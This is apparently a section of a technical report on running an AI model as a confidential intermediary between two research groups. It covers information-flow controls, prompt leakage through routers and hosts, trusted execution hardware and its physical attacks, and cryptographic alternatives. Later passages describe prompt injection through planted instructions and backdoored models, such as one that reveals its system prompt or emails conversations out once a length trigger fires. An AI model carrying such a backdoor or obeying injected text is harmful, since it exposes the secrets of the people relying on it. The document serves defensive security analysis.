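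```
low = true
rich = true
if balance > threshold: low = false
if low: rich = false
if rich: send email
```

The program sends the email only if the balance is high. CaMeL labels a variable secret when the program changes that variable in a line that depends on a secret. With a high balance, the program skips the line that would change "rich", so "rich" keeps its public label and CaMeL allows the email. An outsider would find it hard to get such a program into the system because the planning model reads only trusted text, but a tampered planning model or a dishonest participant who helps to write the program could do it.

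CaMeL also retries after failures, using code outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so a program that keeps retrying can extract all of it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that loops have a similar weakness. If the number of times a program contacts a website equals a secret number, the website's log reveals that number. They suggest limiting such loops or combining the calls into one. FIDES does not cover leaks through the order or timing of actions. An intermediary can avoid most of these leaks by taking the same steps on every run, never retrying because of what the data contain, and answering at a fixed time.

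**Badly written policies.** *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has its own detailed policy, security depends on every policy being correct and complete. Tallam and Miller expect large companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The labels can also be wrong. FIDES assumes that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it. Strict policies can also block useful work, which tempts people to switch them off. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed. An intermediary, however, may need only one release rule, short enough for both sides' lawyers and engineers to read.

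**Users who approve everything.** When the code can't clear an action, most of these systems ask a person. People who see many such requests stop reading them, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Their system asks for fewer approvals by letting a user approve a text instead of each action based on it, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37 over all completed tasks). But if the user overlooks a planted instruction in the text, the system will treat that as trusted too. The researchers assumed that users would notice and stop attacks, so their results don't show how often real users would.

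Kolluri and colleagues do not allow general declassification of private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each action. That suits an assistant with one user, but it works badly between rivals. If A can see the verdict before approving its release, A can block every YES and let every NO through. B then gets no answer when the plans overlap, and can infer the overlap if it knows A's habits. Both groups should approve the release rule before they submit anything, and the code should then apply it without asking either group.

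## What an ordinary AI service does with the text it is sent

A release rule limits what participants can learn from an intermediary, but it doesn't restrict the companies that run it. If research groups A and B use an application built on a commercial AI service, several companies may handle both plans in readable form before the model answers YES or NO. The groups then depend on those companies' contracts and privacy settings, and an experiment published in November 2026 found that some of these protections failed.

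### The path of one prompt

If group A pastes its plan into a web application, the application adds the agreed prompt and sends everything to a router. The router picks a host, a company that runs models on its own computers for paying customers, and may reach the host through a reseller that charges less.

TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, encrypts text between the two ends of each connection. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) points out that the router is usually one of those ends. The router decrypts the request to see which model the customer wants and to convert the request into the host's format, then encrypts it again for the next connection. A reseller that relays the text can read it in the same way. The host decrypts it too, because running a large model on encrypted text is far too slow. An application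 can therefore truthfully promise "encryption in transit" even though four companies can read the plan.

Each of them can also keep a copy. The application's maker may log requests to find faults, and must then protect those logs. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an open server at Vyro AI, a maker of popular chatbot and image apps, that exposed users' prompts and login tokens. The server held two to seven days of logs at a time, but search engines for internet-connected devices had listed it about two months before researchers found it, so anyone who kept copying the logs could have collected the whole two months.

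The router keeps records for billing, and its operator decides whether they include the prompt. The operator also chooses the host and writes the log of that choice, so the customer can't tell from a normal reply where the prompt went. If the first host fails, the router may send the prompt to a second one that the customer never considered.

Companies that host AI models store prompts to run the service, investigate abuse, improve safety or train models. Some keep prompts for days, others for months or indefinitely, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. When another company hosts a model, the model's developer sometimes receives the prompts, but not always.

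Other suppliers may hold data about the customer without seeing any prompts. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which analysed the use of OpenAI's website for programmers. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that the data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or chats.

### Dishonest and compromised routers

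Some routers steal what passes through them. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 428 routers mentioned earlier, used planted credentials to test 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine routers inserted malicious tool calls, and eight of them were free. Of the 18 that misused credentials, 17 used a planted key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and one took money from a digital wallet the researchers owned. The paid routers came from online shops and marketplaces such as Taobao, so the results are weak evidence about large, established routers.

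Customers can try to catch altered tool calls on their own computers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested two such defences on 400 malicious samples. One used a second model, reached through a direct connection to its provider, to review each call. Neither defence was reliable, and the reviewer's success depended heavily on which model was used. Even a perfect reviewer would not keep a research plan confidential, because the router would already have read it.

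Attackers can also break into a router whose operator is honest. Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on LiteLLM, router software that many companies install themselves, and concluded that the attackers probably got in through a part that was exposed to the internet. Such a router can hold the keys to every AI service a company uses and the login details for its database. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that in October 2026 someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, the second such incident that year. It stole credentials and, where the router had a database, copied the tables containing those keys. A company that runs its own router sends its prompts through one fewer outsider, but it then has to defend a machine that handles all of them.

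### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The best evidence about the rest of the path comes from the security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) describes how a team there sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Every prompt contained canaries, which are fake secrets planted so that any later use reveals a leak. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* lists the canaries as a web address, a false login and a working AWS key to an empty account. Each canary existed in only one prompt, so when somebody used one, the team knew which prompt had leaked, which model it was meant for and which route it had taken.

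The team also tried to identify the companies on each route by examining error messages that had passed through several systems and watching which computers fetched images mentioned in the prompts. It mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify.

Most seriously, intruders had apparently broken into at least three hosts. In the largest case they took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July and that none of the three hosts knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. The hosts were processing real customers' prompts alongside the test prompts, and the intruders almost certainly copied those as well.

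Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using the ordinary logging tools of the marketplace where they sold their services.

Some hosts also appeared to ignore their own policies or their customers' settings. Hosts in the United States passed prompts to AI organisations in China, and one planted link appeared in a Chinese company's internal chat. Techno-Science describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the team sent it, and that several other devices opened afterwards. Links were also opened days after being sent in prompts with a zero-retention setting, which is supposed to prevent the service from storing prompts and replies.

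Someone who tries a planted AWS key almost certainly has malicious intent. A visit to a link is weaker evidence, because it may come from an automatic scanner that checks for dangerous websites. But even a harmless scanner that opens a link days later must have got the address from a stored copy, so late visits are good evidence that somebody kept text they should have deleted.

The experiment does not show that every AI company leaks prompts, or how often leaks happen. Two hundred stolen keys among two million prompts is one in 10,000, but a customer who sent everything through the compromised host could have lost all of it. A thief interested only in business plans would have ignored the keys and triggered no alarm.

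It also does not show what happens to prompts that customers send directly to large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The break-ins were at hosting companies, and the resellers worked through a marketplace. Moore recommends going directly to a leading provider, which makes sense because fewer companies then read the text, but the canaries did not measure how well those developers protect prompts.

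### What contracts and settings promise

Business customers usually get some combination of four promises:

| Promise | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after a fixed period | How long the company keeps the text | Reading and copying until then |
| No training | Use of the text to build future models | Storage, and reading by staff |
| Storage only to detect abuse | The purpose of the stored copy | Review of suspicious prompts by software or staff |
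| Zero retention | Storage after the reply | Processing in readable form, and copying by an intruder |

In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for programmers excluded their data from training by default but allowed the company to keep prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Someone who reads only the promise about training could miss the stored copy. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance for financial firms, therefore recommends a contract under which the provider keeps no logs, session data or memory dumps unless both sides agree in writing. A memory dump is a copy of working memory that a computer may save when a program crashes, and it can include any prompt the program was processing.

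After the Dragos study, three hosts published accounts of how text had escaped from their services, each in a different way. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises them. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. At Novita, misconfigured routing for 167 days sent some requests for a model by the Chinese developer MiniMax to MiniMax itself.

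Zero retention would have prevented the loss at Together AI, if the company had honoured it, because there would have been no samples to download. It could not have stopped the attacker at Phala from copying prompts as they arrived. At Novita, the text went to another company, which might not have known about the setting or accepted it. Moore explains that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The promise holds along the whole path only if every company on it makes the same promise and the router passes the setting on.

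OpenRouter, a large router that carried Dragos' test prompts, said nobody had broken into its own systems. It removed three hosts, told customers who might have been affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one host). ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita as the removed hosts, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. These three may not be the hosts where Dragos found intruders, since Novita's account describes a mistake rather than a break-in.

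### When a court wants the text

A company that intends to delete a prompt may have to keep it. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, a federal court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including data from users who had no part in the lawsuit. Torek (2025) explains in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* that the order covered chats that users had deleted and chats in a temporary mode that leaves no history.

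OpenAI objected, and its duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved. In November the court ordered it to give the newspapers and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing those details would do little to protect a secret research plan, because the plan itself would still be in the text.

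OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect programmers' accounts with a zero-retention agreement. Zero retention has an advantage over a 30-day limit here, because a court can order a company to stop deleting its logs, but the company cannot hand over text it never stored.

Privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court, may not protect what a user tells an AI service. The defendant in *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, used Anthropic's model Claude to write reports about his defence and then sent them to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the reports because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no good reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers had not asked him to do the work. Rakoff added that any privileged information the defendant had typed into Claude lost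 its protection, just as if he had told any other outsider.

The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over material she had prepared with ChatGPT. The court treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it was not the same as showing the material to an opponent. Her claim rested on the separate protection for work prepared for a lawsuit, which is harder to lose than the privilege for talking to a lawyer. Both decisions came from trial courts and do not bind other courts.

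Most research plans were never privileged, so the groups would lose no privilege by submitting them. But if A's plan includes its lawyer's opinion on whether a patent would survive a challenge, A should take that part out first. If the groups ever sue each other, each can also ask the court for whatever logs the intermediary's operator has kept.

### What a buyer can check

The buyer should first find out what route the text takes. On a router, this means choosing the hosts by name, switching off automatic replacements and avoiding resellers. Moore also recommends testing whether a privacy setting changes where requests go. If the router uses the same hosts whether zero retention is on or off, the buyer should ask what the setting does.

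Wang and Tian have built a prototype that would make the route easier to check. The customer states which hosts the router may use and when it may switch, for example to host B only after host A has timed out. A program in the router enforces these rules and signs a record of the route, which the customer's software then verifies. In their tests, the delay was less than half a millisecond. The program runs on hardware that hides the text from the router's operator, but the host can still read it.

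The contract should list every subprocessor, meaning any other company that handles the data for the provider, and require notice before the list changes. PromptArmor, which monitors these lists for its customers, finds that they change often. It has repeatedly seen a software company add a new host and soon afterwards start offering models from other developers. A buyer who read the list only when signing the contract would miss these changes.

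Finally, buyers can plant canaries of their own. Free services create them in minutes, and a careful test works like this:

1. Create a different link and a different fake credential for every prompt, and record the route, host and settings for each.
2. Keep some canaries unsent. If someone uses one of these, the leak is in the buyer's own systems or the alarm is faulty.
3. Turn off the model's web access, so that the model doesn't open the links itself.
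4. Send the prompts over several routes that overlap. If canaries leak from two routes that have only one host in common, that host is the likeliest source.
5. Watch for months, since some of Dragos' links came to life that late.

The buyer may need many canaries because a thief may try only a few of the stolen keys. If a thief tries one key in a hundred, chosen at random, the buyer needs 299 canaries on that route for a 95% chance of at least one alarm. Canaries can't detect someone who reads the prompts but never uses a key or opens a link.

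OpenRouter has now adopted this kind of test for its own hosts. Some services also offer filters that remove passwords and keys from prompts before sending them, and these are worth switching on. But the filters recognise a key by its format, so they won't catch a research plan, which has no such format. A and B can't remove the plans themselves, because the model has to compare them. If they can't accept that a host might read the plans, they have to run the model on a computer they both trust or find a host whose hardware prevents its staff from reading the text.

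## Running the model on sealed hardware

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), research groups A and B could rent a computer from a host that neither trusts with its plans. The processor keeps the host's staff from reading the program's memory, and its attestation lets A and B check which program is running before they send anything.

### How the hardware keeps the operator out

Most current services use confidential virtual machines. The processor seals off a whole simulated computer, including its operating system, from the host, the real machine it runs on. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes how this works on AMD's server processors in a system that summarises users' messages. A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the host. The main processor encrypts the virtual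 machine's data before writing them to main memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext.

Encryption alone would not help if the operator could start a different program that printed everything it received. The processor therefore measures the program by computing a hash of the firmware, the core of the operating system and the starting files. The starting files contain the expected hash of the next layer of software, and that layer checks the one after it. Changing one line of code in any layer produces a mismatch. The processor signs the measurement with a key unique to the chip, producing a report called the attestation. A chain of certificates connects that key to the manufacturer.

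A large model also needs a graphics processor (GPU). In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, compares it with reference values from NVIDIA, the chip's maker, and shuts down if the report doesn't match. Otherwise, the CPU and GPU encrypt everything they send each other.

The GPU's memory isn't encrypted. Meta relies on it being hard to tap, because it sits in the same package as the processor and runs very fast. The links between GPUs are also unencrypted on the H100, the NVIDIA chip that Meta uses, though the newer Blackwell chips can encrypt them. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 holds 80, so the model would have to be split across several H100s and would send data derived from both plans over the unencrypted links.

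Sealed hardware barely slows a large model down. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran a chat service inside a sealed H100 and found the added delay negligible for models of around 32 billion parameters.

### Two research groups and one sealed model

For A and B, the exchange could run as follows. Steps 4 to 6 simplify Meta's protocol.

1. A and B agree on a package containing the program, the prompt, the hash of an open model's weights, and a filter that allows only YES, NO or NO RESULT. Each group builds the package from its source code and computes the measurement M that it should produce.
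2. The operator starts the package in a confidential virtual machine. The processor measures it, and the program checks the GPU.
3. The program loads the weights and stops if their hash is wrong.
4. A's software sends a fresh random number n. The program creates a public key p and a matching private key, which never leaves the virtual machine.
5. The processor signs a report

R = Sign(M, v, H(p, n)),

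where v lists the versions of the chip's own software and H is a hash function.

6. A's software checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that v is recent enough, that M is the agreed value and that H(p, n) is correct. The random number rules out an old report, and p ties the report to this connection. Only then does A send its plan, encrypted so that nothing outside the virtual machine can read it.
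7. B's software does the same with its own random number.
8. The program runs the model on both plans, filters the output, sends each group the permitted answer in encrypted form, and shuts down.

A can use the attestation to check which program will receive its plan, but not who is taking part as B. The operator could pose as B, submit one invented plan after another, and learn from each YES what A is working on. The package should therefore contain both groups' public keys and reject any plan that the right group has not signed. Meta's protocol doesn't have to deal with this problem because each WhatsApp request has only one user.

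A program that stores nothing loses its count of answers when it shuts down, so the operator could reset a leakage budget by restarting it. But the restarted program has new keys and can't decrypt plans sent to the old one. It can't give any more answers about A's plan until A resubmits the plan, so A's software should keep its own count of submissions.

In a common variant, the participants encrypt their data beforehand, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a program with the right measurement. This is convenient when data arrive before the program starts, but then the participants have to trust whoever runs the key service.

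### What an attestation proves

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes attestation as a way for users to verify that their program is running unmodified in a genuine TEE. The attestation will still be valid if that program writes both plans to a log that the operator can read. To rule this out, somebody has to read the source code and then compile it to confirm that it produces the measurement M.

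The measurement also covers only what the processor or the program has hashed. Wang and Tian note that measuring a router shows which program it runs, but not which instructions it received for a particular request. Similarly, an operator who could supply the prompt after the program started could ask the model a different question without changing M, so the prompt and the list of permitted answers belong inside the package.

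A matching hash of the weights proves that the GPU is using the file the participants chose. It doesn't show whether the model in that file judges well, keeps secrets or contains a backdoor. It also doesn't make the output safe. If the package allows free text and B's planted instructions cause the model to reveal A's filing date, the TEE will still send the date to B over a secure connection.

In its threat model, Meta dismisses prompt injection as a way to steal messages because, it says, features built on the system share no data with anyone else. That argument doesn't apply to an intermediary, whose purpose is to share a result with someone else. It doesn't fully hold for WhatsApp either, because a user can allow web searches. The model can then send up to five queries of 100 characters each out of the TEE in readable form, and Meta gives prompt injection as one reason for limiting their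 number. Five hundred characters would be enough to describe the main idea of many inventions, so A and B should leave web search out of their package.

### What outsiders can inspect in deployed systems

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Willison (2024) noted that outside experts need a way to verify that the data centre is running the software they audited. To provide this, Apple publishes every production version, and its devices send data only to servers that attest to running a published one. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains that researchers can inspect each release, check it against the public log, run it on a Mac and modify it. They get source code for only some components and have to study the rest as compiled programs,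 which is much slower.

The system originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. In June 2026, MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* reported that Apple was extending it to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions for machines outside Apple's control. A tamper-evident ledger lists all the hardware in use. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so a key stolen from one manufacturer isn't enough to forge it. Apple also wrote that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

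Google's system gives outsiders less to examine, since Google makes the AI chips, owns the building and issues the servers' secret keys. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the first servers a user's device reaches run in AMD TEEs, while the Gemini models run on Google's chips, on a platform that Google considers comparable to a typical TEE. The device checks the first server, and the servers behind it check each other. An internal Google service issues keys to servers that pass Google's checks, and devices connect only to servers that have a key.

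Outsiders can read a summary of an audit by the security company NCC Group and see hashes of the server programs in a public ledger. They could tell from the hashes that a program had changed, but they can't use them to check the program for flaws. In November 2025, Google said that a later release would let experts inspect the attestation evidence itself.

Meta gives eligible researchers all the compiled programs but keeps the models and system prompts private. Cloudflare, an outside company, logs the hashes of everything, including the private files, so Meta can't replace a model without leaving an entry. Meta describes this as a simple log, without the mathematical structure that would expose tampering, so users depend on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Users can also export a report of what WhatsApp sent for processing, with the attestation for each server involved. NCC Group (2025) also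 audited the message summaries, including the choice of model and the prompts, which other researchers can't see.

Services for businesses are newer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in September the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to a service that gives each customer separate machines. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models so auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data.

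OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes isolated hardware that keeps prompts and replies hidden from OpenAI and that customers can verify. But IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works or when it would launch. Until OpenAI explains how it works, customers have no more evidence of confidentiality than an ordinary privacy policy gives them.

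Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a new system that is easy to confuse with these. It stores prompts and replies in the customer's cloud account instead of Anthropic's. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers who use the Mythos and Fable models must keep this text for 30 days, but they hold the encryption keys, and Anthropic's software scans the text for signs of attacks. This gives a single company more control over its own data, but it would suit A and B poorly, because whichever owned the account would hold a readable copy of the other's plan for a month.

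Anthropic has also explored a design for sealed processing in which a small program decrypts each request and passes it to the AI chip, while the rest of the server software has no access to readable text. Engineers could then change most of the software often without affecting security, and auditors would have much less code to read.

| System | Sealed hardware | What outsiders can inspect | What stays closed or unproven |
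|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; at Google, Intel and NVIDIA | All compiled programs, some source code, public log, test servers | Most source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors, Google's AI chips | Hashes of programs, audit summary | Attestation evidence, as of November 2025 |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Compiled programs (eligible researchers), log of hashes, user reports | Models and system prompts |
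| Cohere Model Vault | Confidential computing | Server software, once published | Server software, until then |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Isolated, attested hardware | Nothing public yet | Technical design |

Apple's system is the most open of these, but all five run software that the provider wrote. A and B can learn more about their intermediary if they rent sealed machines from a cloud provider and load their own package, because they can read every line of it.

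### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers broke TEEs from both Intel and AMD with cheap equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail, the last of three attacks, came only weeks after Battering RAM, from a team that included researchers at KU Leuven, and WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. In all three, the attacker puts a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and its memory.

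| Attack | Cost | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Read and changed protected data on Intel machines; defeated attestation on AMD machines |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and other signing keys from an AMD machine |

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) relies on a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The processors have to encrypt up to a terabyte quickly, so they use a deterministic method, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the ciphertext but can recognise it when it appears again.

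When Intel's software signs an attestation, it fills a table with intermediate values and then looks up entries in an order that depends on the secret key. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries as the program wrote them and watched which ones it looked up, which let them work out the key piece by piece from a single signature. They bought their equipment second-hand and needed little more than tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000.

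With the stolen key, they could sign a false report for any program on any computer. They also passed off another machine's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran a chat service that appeared to be sealed but had no protection. In step 6 above, A's software would have accepted the false report and sent A's plan to the attacker.

An attacker without access to the machine that A and B are using can use any genuine machine of the same type, anywhere, unless the participants accept only particular chips. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or keeping a list of approved processors. Meta's log of authorised host identities and Apple's hardware ledger can serve as such lists. Such a list would stop someone with a key from a second-hand server, but not an employee who attached an interposer to a listed machine.

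Intel and AMD are unlikely to fix this soon. Both consider physical attacks outside what their TEEs promise to prevent, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption in existing chips with a software update. In its threat model, Meta still counts encrypted memory among its defences against physical attack, which looks optimistic after TEE.fail. Meta also relies on guarded buildings and on routing that hides which machine receives which user's request.

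The attack on Intel machines requires both physical access and control of the host's operating system, a combination that outsiders rarely have but an operator has by definition. A large cloud provider's staff would have to smuggle equipment into a guarded building, while the owner of a small hosting company could work undisturbed for weeks. For this reason, neither A nor B should host the machine, however good its attestation looks.

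Some attacks need no equipment. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated the integrity protection of AMD's TEE. It also lists a flaw that Google found in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which let an attacker load a malicious update. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and participants can use the version list v in the attestation to refuse a machine that lacks the update. WhatsApp, for example, has a minimum version built in.

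### What packet sizes, timing and caches reveal

A TEE encrypts what it sends but doesn't hide the size or timing of the packets. Chat services usually stream a reply a few tokens at a time, which produces a pattern that depends on the text. In the Whisper Leak attack, Microsoft researchers trained programs to recognise one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from these patterns. Across 28 models, the programs often scored above 98% on a measure where a perfect classifier scores 100%.

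They also estimated how the attack would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For many models, the program flagged 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic and no unrelated ones. An observer watching a whole country's traffic could therefore identify, with near certainty, some of the people discussing the topic, but would miss most of them.

The researchers tried adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting dummy packets. Each measure weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. An intermediary doesn't need to stream its answer, so it can avoid the problem by sending the single message of fixed size and timing recommended earlier. The groups should also pad their submissions to the same length, since the size of an upload shows roughly how much a group has written.

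Caches shared between customers are a separate danger. Stanford researchers who tested 17 model services in late 2024 found seven in which one customer's prompt could speed up the reply to another customer who sent the same opening text. A TEE does not prevent this if several customers share the sealed program. Giving each customer a separate cache does. Meta's stricter solution, discarding the stored calculations after every request, also works but means repeating them.

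A program can also spy on another program on the same processor through the hardware cache, a small, fast memory they share. In an attack called Prime and Probe, a hostile program fills this cache with its own data, waits, and then times how quickly it can read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the sealed program used. AMD excludes this class of attack from its TEE's guarantees. Apple publishes and attests the host's software as well, so that an operator can't secretly install a spying program next to the sealed one. A and B could rent the whole machine to keep other customers off it, but the operator would still control the host.

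Monitoring can create side channels too. Meta's operators can see how busy a sealed machine's GPU is and how much power it draws, though only at a time resolution that Meta considers safe. These readings might be enough to show how long an intermediary model took to make a comparison. Generating a fixed number of tokens on every run, as Duddu and He do, would hide most of the difference in running time.

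### Enforcing and checking erasure

Customers can't verify that their data has been deleted, because a machine that has kept a copy looks the same from outside as one that hasn't. They therefore have to trust a zero-retention promise, such as the one in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). With a trusted execution environment (TEE), they can check before sending their data that the program has no way to keep it.

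Meta's system limits where a message can be stored or sent. The program that handles requests has no database and writes nothing to storage. It keeps no conversation history, so WhatsApp resends the earlier messages with each new one. Operators can't log in. The sealed machine exports only log entries that match an approved list, which is part of the measured software. Unfiltered logs can leave only during start-up, before the machine has created the key for its first connection. Researchers can check the programs for violations of these rules, and attestation then confirms that the same programs are running.

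Encryption makes the final step easier. Each virtual machine has its own memory key, so once the processor discards that key, whatever remains in main memory is unreadable. Each connection also uses temporary keys, so an operator who recorded the encrypted traffic can't decrypt it later by taking over the machine. GPU memory has to be cleared because it was never encrypted. NVIDIA's sealed mode protects it when the chip resets, and A and B can require a reset after each comparison.

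Meta reboots its virtual machines regularly, and Apple restarts its shared model software after short periods, which limits how long an undetected flaw can expose data. But useful features tend to require keeping some data between requests. For example, ConductAtlas recorded a list of topics from Apple's updated security guide that includes an agent that keeps "bounded cross-request state" during a conversation. An intermediary that gives one answer can avoid keeping such state by starting afresh for every comparison.

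### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each result is also encrypted, so the server can repeat these operations until it has an encryption of the model's answer. Each multiplication adds noise to the ciphertext, and the server has to run a slow refreshing procedure before the noise destroys the result. A and B would each hold part of a joint key, so they could decrypt the answer only together.

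With secure multi-party computation (MPC), A and B can do without a server. Suppose that A's plan, converted to numbers, is x. A picks random numbers r, gives them to B, and keeps s = x − r. Neither r nor s reveals anything about x without the other. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying such numbers by its weights W, and since the weights are public,

Wx = Wr + Ws,

so B can compute Wr and A can compute Ws without exchanging a word. The difficulty comes when the model multiplies two secret numbers, as it does whenever it relates one token to another. If the second number is y = t + u, then

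xy = (r + s)(t + u) = rt + ru + st + su.

B holds r and t, and A holds s and u, so B can compute rt alone and A can compute su alone, but ru and st each need a number from both sides. Computing these safely requires extra messages or specially prepared random numbers. Operations that aren't simple sums and products, such as turning scores into probabilities, require even more. A model performs these operations in every layer for every token.

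The resulting delay explains why deployed services use TEEs. Das and colleagues put it at two minutes or more per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, while a model of that size writes many tokens a second on sealed hardware.

Cryptography would also protect the secrets only from the operator and the hardware's manufacturer. The model's answer would still reveal as much, and a planted glossary would mislead the model as easily.

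For some questions, A and B can avoid both the slow calculation and the TEE. Each group uses its own computer to run the agreed model on its own plan, and has the model fill in the typed form described earlier. MPC then compares only the two short forms, an exact calculation small enough to finish quickly. Neither group has to trust an operator or a hardware manufacturer with its plan. When a form isn't enough and the model has to read both plans side by side, sealed hardware is currently the only practical way to keep the plans hidden from the operator.

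## Checking the model itself: backdoors, tampering and substitution

Sealed hardware stops the operator from reading research groups A and B's plans, but it runs whatever model the groups have agreed on, even one that serves someone else's interests. Shumailov and colleagues assumed that someone had vetted the model for backdoors before it read any secrets, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model. The groups can still rule out some kinds of tampering and limit what a hostile model could leak.

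### How a model comes to work for someone else

An outsider can tamper with a model as early as training by planting poisoned data on the public web. Once an open model is finished, someone can retrain it and upload the altered weights under a familiar name. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that a model file can contain ordinary malware, which runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Malware scanners look for such code but can't recognise bad behaviour that the model has learned.

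A developer may give its model a hidden preference, perhaps for companies it has invested in. A company's name alone would be enough to trigger the preference, and the model could tip a close verdict without writing anything unusual. Outsiders can also try to create a preference by planting comments in public discussions, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, a tiny model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured name 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Instruction training then removed about 60% of the effect, and over 85% in models ten to twenty times larger. A and B can test for a preference by submitting the same invented plans with the names swapped. Removing names from the real plans takes away the most obvious cue.

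Finally, a host can leave the weights alone and serve a different model, usually a cheaper one.

### A backdoor in a confidentiality task

Suppose B has an ally among the people who trained the model. The model compares plans correctly in every test A runs. But when B's plan contains the trigger, the model answers YES if A will file a patent this year and NO otherwise. This resembles the glossary that B planted in an earlier example, except that B's plan now contains no instruction or odd definition, so an auditor who reads the plan after a dispute may find nothing wrong. The ally needs B's help because only A and B receive the answer.

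In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) came close to demonstrating this. They trained a model to copy its confidential system prompt into the reply whenever the input reached 64 tokens. The inputs contained no suspicious words. When given system prompts it had never seen in training, the model copied them in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67, so it had learned a general rule to reveal whatever secret was there. In another test, the trigger was the length of the whole conversation, so ordinary users set it off just by talking long enough. The model then tried to email the conversation to an outside address in 75% of conversations longer than 700 tokens and 1% of those under 500.

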